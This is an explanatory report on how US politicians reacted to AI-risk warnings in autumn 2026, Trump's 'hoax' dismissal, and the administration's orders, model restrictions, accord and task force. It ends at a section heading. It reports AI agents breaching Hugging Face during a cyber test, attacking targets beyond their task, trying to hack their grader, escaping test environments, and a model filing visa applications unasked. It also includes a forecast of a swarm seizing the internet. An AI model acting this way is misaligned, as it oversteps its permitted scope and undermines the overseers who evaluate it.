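# How potential Democratic presidential candidates answered fears about AI in September 2026, and how Trump dismissed them

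## What did the AP report describe, and what had set it off?

In September 2026, several Democrats who may run for US president in 2028 hurried to show that they took warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) seriously, while President Donald Trump, a Republican, called the warnings a hoax. Colvin (2026) described the contrast in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, published by the Associated Press (AP) on Friday 18 September. By her account, the Democrats also conceded that governors could do only so much, because their authority ends at the state border, AI is a global technology, and the federal government was reluctant to step in.

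Colvin presented four politicians as potential candidates, people widely expected to consider a run in 2028. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had signed an order that same Friday to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies and on kill switches, which let developers shut down their own AI systems in an emergency. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had given a speech on AI risk the day before and asked for federal safety rules. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors inside the leading AI companies and an international treaty. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona was about to introduce a bill that would have AI companies pay into a fund to support workers whom the technology disrupts.

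Other politicians appear in her report without that label. Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other senator, had been asking the Senate's Republican leaders for a select committee on AI and called the technology a "true existential threat". In Michigan's closely fought Senate race, Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wanted to halt research on the most advanced systems, and Republican Mike Rogers wanted to slow development until the government could catch up.

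Colvin quotes Trump's dismissals, writes that Democrats "quickly pounced", and gives Ossoff's speech as her first example, but Ossoff spoke before Trump wrote his "HOAX" post. The speech was at a rally on the weekend of 12 and 13 September, and Trump wrote the post on Monday the 14th, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Ossoff did complain at the rally about a president who calls people fools for worrying, so he may have had earlier remarks in mind.

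Colvin's main caveat was that AI mattered less in races further down the ballot. At a rally on 16 September in New York's 17th congressional district, a highly competitive seat, the audience cheered when the Democratic candidate, Cait Conley, vowed to ban data centres, the computing sites that AI runs on. Nobody there spoke directly about AI or its risks. A data centre moratorium is a temporary ban on building such sites, and a town or state can adopt one while every AI company carries on with its research. It differs from a pause, which would halt the development of more capable AI models for a set time or until conditions are met.

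Some local candidates also feared the AI industry's political spending. That summer, AI companies had spent millions to defeat Alex Bores in a congressional primary. Bores, a New York state lawmaker, had championed an AI safety bill. Much of such spending runs through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, noted on 11 September that rival tech super PACs had already spent heavily that year.

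The AP report's claim about the whole field is based on only four potential candidates, and its claim about local races has even less support, from a single rally. But at least five more Democrats with presidential prospects spoke up about AI in the ten days before the report, which supports the claim about the field.

### The electoral calendar

Colvin's report came out less than seven weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Midterms are held halfway through a president's four-year term, and voters fill every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. The next presidential election is in November 2028. Trump cannot be elected again because he is in his second term.

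Few politicians admit this early that they are running, so "potential candidate" is a judgement by reporters and party insiders about who is likely to run. Crilly (2026) reported in *2028 shadow dance is coming to an end* that several notable hopefuls still would not say on 20 October whether they would enter the race. The Republican vice president, JD Vance, was the latest to avoid the question.

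Colvin wrote that Democrats sensed a political opening in both the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential race. Most of the people she named were not on the ballot in 2026 but might run for president in 2028. Ossoff had a stake in both elections, since he was also seeking re-election to the Senate in a state that Trump had won in 2024. A politician risks little by making a statement on a new subject, and a statement made in 2026 can be quoted in 2028. Their concern may still be sincere, but how quickly they spoke is poor evidence of how much they have thought about the problem.

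### The attack on Hugging Face

The September warnings drew on a July security incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported the incident in the middle of that month, and on 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its own models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how good the models were at cyberattack. It named one as GPT-5.6 Sol and described the other, which it had not released, as "even more capable", according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026).

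Both were frontier models, a term for the most capable AI models at a given time. During the test they worked as AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers as well as answering questions. OpenAI called the result an "unprecedented cyber incident". Reporters emphasized that the models had acted on their own, as in CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part and found it "mind-blowing" that the models had done it all autonomously.

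Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, described the agents' conduct more fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He pointed to an investigation by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, and wrote of a swarm of many agents acting together. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some, in Amodei's words, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

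However, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability when the attack happened, so "rogue" fits their choice of target better than it fits the hacking. The more vivid language also comes from Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, though he wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an AP story, confirms the outline. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

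The attack started an argument about policy almost at once. On 23 July, Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026) reported a debate over stronger "guardrails". Politicians use that word for any limit on AI, from a kill switch to an outside audit to a ban on certain uses, so a call for guardrails does not specify which limit the speaker wants.

Yet most potential candidates did not rush to speak out in July. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that, a month after the attack became public, only one of nearly 20 potential candidates gave a direct answer when asked whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. The article also described the field as scrambling to catch a growing public backlash against AI, so these politicians were already thinking about the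 subject but had not settled what to say. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, however, had signed a law requiring outside safety audits of AI models by 6 July, before OpenAI said anything about Hugging Face (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

### A resignation from Anthropic

On Tuesday 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's statement, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model gains most of its general ability from very large amounts of data, so his work had gone into making models more capable. He had been at Anthropic only since May, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026), so most of his inside knowledge must have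 come from OpenAI.

Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and a self-improving system can build better versions of itself. Coxon expected systems that could soon hack anything and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The AP report, more cautiously, attributed that belief to only "some" of them.

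Coxon's case was narrower than the slogan about gambling suggests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards clearly and go on anyway because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such a technology. He was leaving the industry altogether.

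How much weight Coxon's account of colleagues' beliefs and the effects of competition deserves depends on whether other insiders recognise it. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct about the belief. Alignment science is research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. "We do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," he added, and said the company was not clearly on track to have one. He disagreed with Coxon about blame, because he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His estimate is a personal judgement, and his post gave no calculation for it, but he was in charge of the alignment work and was staying in the job.

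The episode was more damaging than a resignation elsewhere might have been, because Anthropic has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading AI companies. Its founders left OpenAI to start it in 2021, and both companies were also preparing to go public.

The AP reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. When Beeton reproduced the first post in November, the copy showed 176 million views.

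### Twenty-two politicians in a day

Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected politicians had replied directly to Coxon, calling for legislation to regulate AI. They included two governors, seven senators and thirteen members of the House of Representatives, and all but three were Democrats. The best published source for the total is Beeton's article in The Big Picture, a political newsletter, but it does not independently confirm the figure. Beeton took the number from Michael Adams, an X user who had compiled a list of names, and reproduced his post.

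The times on the two posts, as Beeton copied them, support at least the timing. They put Adams's list about 23 hours after Coxon's announcement. Adams also wrote "so far" and "at least", so he was giving a minimum.

The list includes only a small share of officeholders. Its seven senators are 7% of the Senate, its thirteen representatives are 3% of the House, and its two governors are 4% of governors. It also covers only direct replies on one platform, so it counts a one-sentence reply but leaves out press releases and television appearances. The list is good evidence that some Democrats reacted very quickly and that few Republicans did so in the same way on the same day, but it is weak evidence of how many members of either party were worried.

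Beeton found several presidential prospects among the Democrats who weighed in: Pritzker, Kelly, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Representative Ro Khanna, whose California district includes Silicon Valley. Pritzker issued a formal statement calling for immediate action from the industry and Washington. Murphy wanted regulation that would let research continue safely. Khanna asked for a new federal agency, among many other things. Of the five, only Kelly is also among the potential candidates in Colvin's report.

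Within the same 24 hours, on 9 September, Newsom signed two bills on AI safety and transparency and told the Trump administration to get off the sidelines. The legislature had already passed the bills, so they were not a response to Coxon, though the signing and the press release may have been. Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary who held no elected office, set out his position on NBC's *Meet the Press* on Sunday 13 September. Asked whether AI threatened humanity, he said "of course" it did.

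Beeton wrote that many politicians, including several likely contenders, had to play catch-up. That seems fair for Kelly, Murphy and others. It fits Newsom only in part, and it fits Pritzker badly because of his July law.

Some of the movement in Congress also built on earlier work. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. It also described the post as having "reignited" a bipartisan push for a federal safety law, which implies that the push began before the post.

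### Amodei's argument for a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words. He argued that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Coxon had been a little-known researcher, whereas Amodei ran one of the companies Coxon had accused.

Amodei said he had changed his mind over the previous few months because of Hugging Face and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He attributed the speedup mainly to AI systems' growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thought it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

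The swarm in that attack did little damage, but Amodei wrote that a considerably more capable swarm that was just as misaligned (just as far from pursuing what its developers wanted) could have caused a catastrophe. Because AI capabilities were rising fast, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary safeguards.

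Counted from the essay's date, the forecast window runs from March to September 2027, so by early December 2026 events had neither confirmed nor refuted the forecast. Amodei was also describing only what a swarm could do if capability grew and alignment did not improve with it. Much of the coverage repeated the deadline without that condition. The headline of *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) includes the timeframe and the internet takeover, and the summary above *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the internet falling "as soon as six months from now".

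The assumption that misalignment stays constant is the weaker part of the argument. Both companies had changed how they tested models after the summer's incidents, which might make a repeat less likely. Amodei answered that nobody should treat the attack as one company's failure, and that every frontier AI company should act as if it had happened to them.

He also answered the objection that people had proposed slowing AI down since 2023 and he had not joined them. He said researchers could have done little with the extra time in 2023, because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattack. He compared studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, models misbehaved in ways that researchers could examine, so an extra year or two of alignment research before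 AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay asks for three things:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body such as METR continuing access, much like an employee's, so that the team can check safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.
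2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of this would be legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach understandings with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

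Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that companies should take adequate time to make models safe while outsiders confirm it. In November, Amodei (2026) said more bluntly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also restated the international step as talks with China on AI safety while the United States maintains its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced technology abroad.

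Anthropic immediately committed to only the first item on the list, which was to let outsiders watch, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. It did not promise to slow down. The limits on speed are in the second item, which depends on competitors and governments. Amodei also wanted governments to require other frontier companies to accept evaluators. Politicians could draw at least two proposals from the essay: a law requiring outside evaluators, and legal protection for companies that slow down together.

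### Support from rival companies

Three other executives agreed on social media the same weekend that a slower pace was needed, Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* in the *New York Times*. They were Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Elon Musk, whose rocket company SpaceX also develops AI; and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. On Monday 14 September, Microsoft published its own code of conduct, meant to ensure that humans control AI.

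Altman came closest to agreeing with Amodei on principle. "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," he wrote, and he thought a slower pace was well worth its drawbacks. But he asked less of government. Amodei wanted states to require embedded evaluators and help companies coordinate, whereas Altman said the industry would need Washington's help with international coordination. Those who agreed that AI should slow down had not agreed on a law, and not everyone in the industry supported a slowdown. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had described the risks as overblown.

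People who favoured regulation were suspicious when companies took the unusual step of asking for limits on their own product. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. It had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares, citing a potential market it estimated at $30 trillion. A slowdown that binds every company leaves the leader in front, and Amodei had recommended a coordinated one as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

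That is a reason to want someone other than Amodei to write the terms. It doesn't weaken the evidence from July, which came from OpenAI's admission about its own models. It also doesn't weaken Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, which is unlikely to have helped a company about to sell shares.

The executives' calls made it easier for politicians to propose new rules for AI, because after 12 September several of the best-known people in the industry were on record saying the danger was real. Candidates who want to regulate an industry can usually expect its leaders to say the danger is imaginary. Rogers, the Republican in Michigan, called for a slowdown on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. In a speech on 17 September, Shapiro asked for federal rules on independent third-party oversight, which is close to what Amodei had proposed. Newsom signed his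 order the next day, and on his podcast he said that Washington "needs to do its job".

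## What did Trump and his administration say and do?

Trump first answered Amodei's essay on Sunday 13 September, the day after it came out. He was watching the Irish Open at his golf resort in Doonbeg when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins." He also said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but named no particular limit. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" whom he did not identify, according to Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026).

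By Monday he had dropped the concession. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) counted six posts by him that day on Truth Social, his social network. He called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX" and himself the "Hoax Buster". He likened it to warnings about climate change and the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links with Russia. He called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" and said Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". As proof, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things (quoted by ABC News).

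The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang during a live interview Huang was giving at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Huang put the president on speakerphone in front of thousands of executives and investors, and Trump assured them that "the robots will not be taking over". The two agreed there was too much alarmism. Huang knows the industry as well as anyone, but his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. His interest deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's. Vance and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also backed Trump.

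Calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" implies both that AI will not escape human control and that the people warning about it are lying. Nobody could settle the first claim in September 2026. The evidence is against the second, since OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face and Hubinger's warning about Anthropic both counted against their own companies. People may be wrong about such things without lying. Trump gave no technical reason why a takeover could not happen, and mostly argued that limits on AI would harm the country.

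### The race with China

A US law binds American companies but not Chinese ones. If AI will decide which country is strongest, a country that slows down alone could permanently lose its lead. Trump said on 29 September that there would be no "second place". He also argued in Ireland that winning would itself help with the dangers, presumably because the leading country can set the terms. Amodei, who opposes a pause and wants to keep export controls on China, accepts much of this argument.

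How much a slowdown would hurt the United States depends on how far ahead it is. Trump said it was "leading by a lot", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is critical of him, also describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly ahead. But a long lead suggests that the country can tolerate some delay. If the lead is only a few months, Trump's argument against slowing down is stronger, but his boast is wrong. Neither he nor Huang estimated how much delay any particular rule would cause.

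The kind of limit matters as much, because a halt to development steadily reduces the lead, while a company can keep working during an outside audit. Trump treated every proposal as if it would halt development.

Trump also asserted that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would let nothing stand in AI's way. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, noted that Trump did not say where Xi had announced it. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published a warning about AI on 13 September. But the warning is only limited evidence against Trump's claim, because Chen feared that foreign powers would use AI against China. He called the technology "the main battleground for global technological competition", a view that would give China's government a motive to speed up.

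Later in September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. This shows some willingness to talk about accidents, but falls far short of a willingness to slow down together. Trump played down even this. On 29 September, he said America was ahead and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?"

If the race with China rules out limits on American companies, it also counts against the administration's own limits. In June the administration had restricted the release of American models, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) judged that these restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. A long slowdown by American companies alone would probably reduce the country's lead, but nobody in the administration showed that a few weeks of testing, or a permanent team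 of inspectors, would do the same.

### Bankruptcy, growth and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". It is a fair question, and Karpf's suspicion of Anthropic's motives starts from a similar one. One answer is that the executives did not expect the rules to ruin them, because the limits Amodei wanted would also bind their rivals.

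In June, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for nineteen days, a harsher measure than any audit, yet by September the company was profitable and preparing to sell shares. This is only a rough test, since a permanent restriction could do far more damage, but it does not suggest that oversight would bankrupt the industry. Share prices did fall on 14 September amid the growing alarm, so investors evidently saw some threat to profits.

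Trump's argument that AI drives economic growth was better supported. He called AI and data centres "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), an AP article, reports that spending on data centres and their equipment had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, though the gains to investment accounts went to higher-income Americans. Trump's own example was weaker. Google had just announced that it would invest €13 billion in four data centre sites in Finland, and Trump attributed the decision to the difficulty of getting permits in the United States, without citing any statement from Google.

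Whether to permit new data centres is a separate question from whether AI models are safe, but Trump combined the two when he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers". A moratorium on data centres would directly reduce the investment he was praising, while a rule requiring OpenAI to admit outside inspectors would not stop anyone from building data centres. The size of the boom is also not evidence of whether the models are under control.

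David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House "AI czar", supplied the theory behind the word "conspiracy". He had described AI alarm as the product of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. As Coxon's warning spread in early September, Sacks and the other hosts of the *All-In* podcast suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation). They connected it to the election season and the threat from open-source AI (models that anyone can download and run). Companies that sell access to closed models do have a commercial reason to want rules that hamper free competitors.

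Basu reported the charge of coordination, without any evidence for it, as a "counter-narrative" among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, to which Trump had added his own grievances. Donors do fund organisations that campaign on AI risk, and the AI industry funds its own side of the argument, including through the super PACs. Funding helps to explain how far a message travels, but it doesn't affect whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The timing is also a problem for the theory, because the attack happened in July and the government itself had been worried about AI-assisted hacking since the spring.

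### The order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to the Center for American Progress, this led to the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A paragraph later, it acknowledges that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations that require coordinated action".

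Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers. The part on frontier models works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision depends on a classified test of the model's ability at cyberattack and cyberdefence.
2. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
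3. The developer and the government together pick "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners. The public might wait longer, though accounts of the order often describe the window as 30 days before public release. Taking part is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

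The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It said the scheme could miss dangerous models if a big developer stayed out, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short. It also found that some of the tasks resembled those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had cancelled on his first day back in office, but that the emphasis had moved from safety, such as whether a model follows human values, to security against cyberattack.

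Some critics thought the order regulated too little, and others thought it regulated too much. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that it created the framework for a workable system but did not make the system mandatory. Opponents of regulation saw the framework itself as the danger. One writer in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, on the online forum LessWrong, compared the order with a leaked draft that Trump had declined to sign because it was too regulatory. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. The writer called the order a significant defeat for Sacks's wing of the administration and expected it to grow into a licensing regime.

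The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against any federal power to hold up the release of AI models. It said later administrations would use that power as a political weapon, however good its designers' intentions. The institute preferred to rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models before release with the companies' consent.

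### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed a mandatory restriction on Anthropic. The Commerce Department, acting under export control rules, directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, three days earlier.

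The directive was about foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explained this in an argument that Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarised. The government thus found in June that it already had something like a kill switch. Access returned on 1 July. Rozenshtein objected that the government had shown enormous power over frontier AI without any coherent legal standard for when to use it.

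Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary". Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered it. The decision was based on no formal test or agreed threshold, and it came after customers had begun to depend on the models. The administration's motives were also unclear, because the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying to label it a security risk. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

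Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said publicly that it was limiting the release at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" on X, because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

Trump was drawing on this record when he wrote that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing bad things. His administration did stop the company, but he cannot use the episode to show that AI needs no controls, because it was itself a severe control. It also depended on a Commerce Department directive and existing law, and a president's intelligence cannot replace either.

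### Whether "no regulation" describes the policy

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing under another name. No law requires an AI company to get permission before it releases a model. But after 12 June every developer knew what might happen if it released one that the government disliked, and OpenAI complied with a mere request two weeks later. Conner's think tank is close to the Democratic Party, so he had a political reason to make the charge. *Transformer* and the writer on LessWrong had reached similar conclusions from other starting points.

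The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August and refused to publish it, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported leaked details. A covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one the public cannot download) that has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.

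The framework does not cover open models, which include China's best-known systems. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those systems (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The administration therefore put its pressure on the American companies whose lead Trump wanted to protect.

Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare on 13 October, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, or whether participating companies are still allowed to share their models with foreign governments. The secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. In an earlier article, Conner imagined an administration that names the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. He had no evidence that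 this had happened, and his point was that outsiders would not know if it did.

There are good reasons to doubt that "licensing" is the right word. Conner's case depends on two episodes within a month. In one, the government acted after the release and only against foreign access. In the other, the company agreed to the government's request. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, and a legal analysis at Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme without a statute behind it. By the autumn, the administration had something closer to a veto, which it had used once, under rules it would not make public.

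But "no regulation" is a worse description than "licensing", because it leaves out the most forceful thing any American government had done to an AI company. It fits only what Trump said and the laws he declined to seek.

None of this would have dealt with the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI. The framework applies shortly before release, and in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A dangerous model could therefore cause harm before any official had looked at it. The AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* said the leaked terms did not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

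### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the "HOAX" posts, Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to lunch at the White House, where he signed an agreement with six people: Amodei, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Microsoft is not on the AP's list of signatories.

The AP reported that the accord contains four voluntary steps and described three of them. Each company will put "robust internal controls" in place, work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentioned protections against unintended access to computer systems, which directly address the Hugging Face attack and may be the fourth step.

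Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Johnson, who was at the meeting, described it more exactly to reporters as a "statement of principles" with commitments "that are voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump also promised that the companies would be "policing each other", but the three steps that the AP described give them no way to do this, because each auditor's findings go to a committee of the audited company's own board.

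Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before. They also collected reactions from academics. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that anyone should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation, arguing that the public suffers the consequences when developers take risks.

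Companies sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the lunch, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though no accord or law required it to. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a company under more financial pressure could decide differently.

The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's posts. He signed it on the same day that he said, at the launch of a government chatbot, "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution. He also promised there that the government would not support calls for "guardrails". That promise conflicts with the accord unless the steps it describes, which include independent auditors and board committees, do not count as guardrails.

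### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said at the lunch that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On Sunday 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that three other officials lead it with him: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

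The task force's wider membership includes the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Sacks, who had called the alarm about AI a "psyop", would now help assess it.

Trump directed the task force to ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), it was also to prevent "overregulation". Its main product is to be a report, due within 120 days, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

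The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120 days, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers in three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses
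- "model control and accountability"

The last of these appears to include the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. Trump's task force asked scientists to look into that possibility a month after he called it a hoax.

The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House, but they did divide up some work. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the September accord. Michael was to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. If the system works, the government would no longer have to wait for a company to publish its own account, as OpenAI did in July.

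That week the four leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Their first case was an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them, and without a legal duty to report, incident reporting depends on the companies' goodwill. The precedent of 12 June may still have given the warning some force.

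If the 120 days are counted from the meeting on 15 October, the report is due on 12 February 2027, more than three months after the midterms.

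## What did Democratic governors do with the powers they had?

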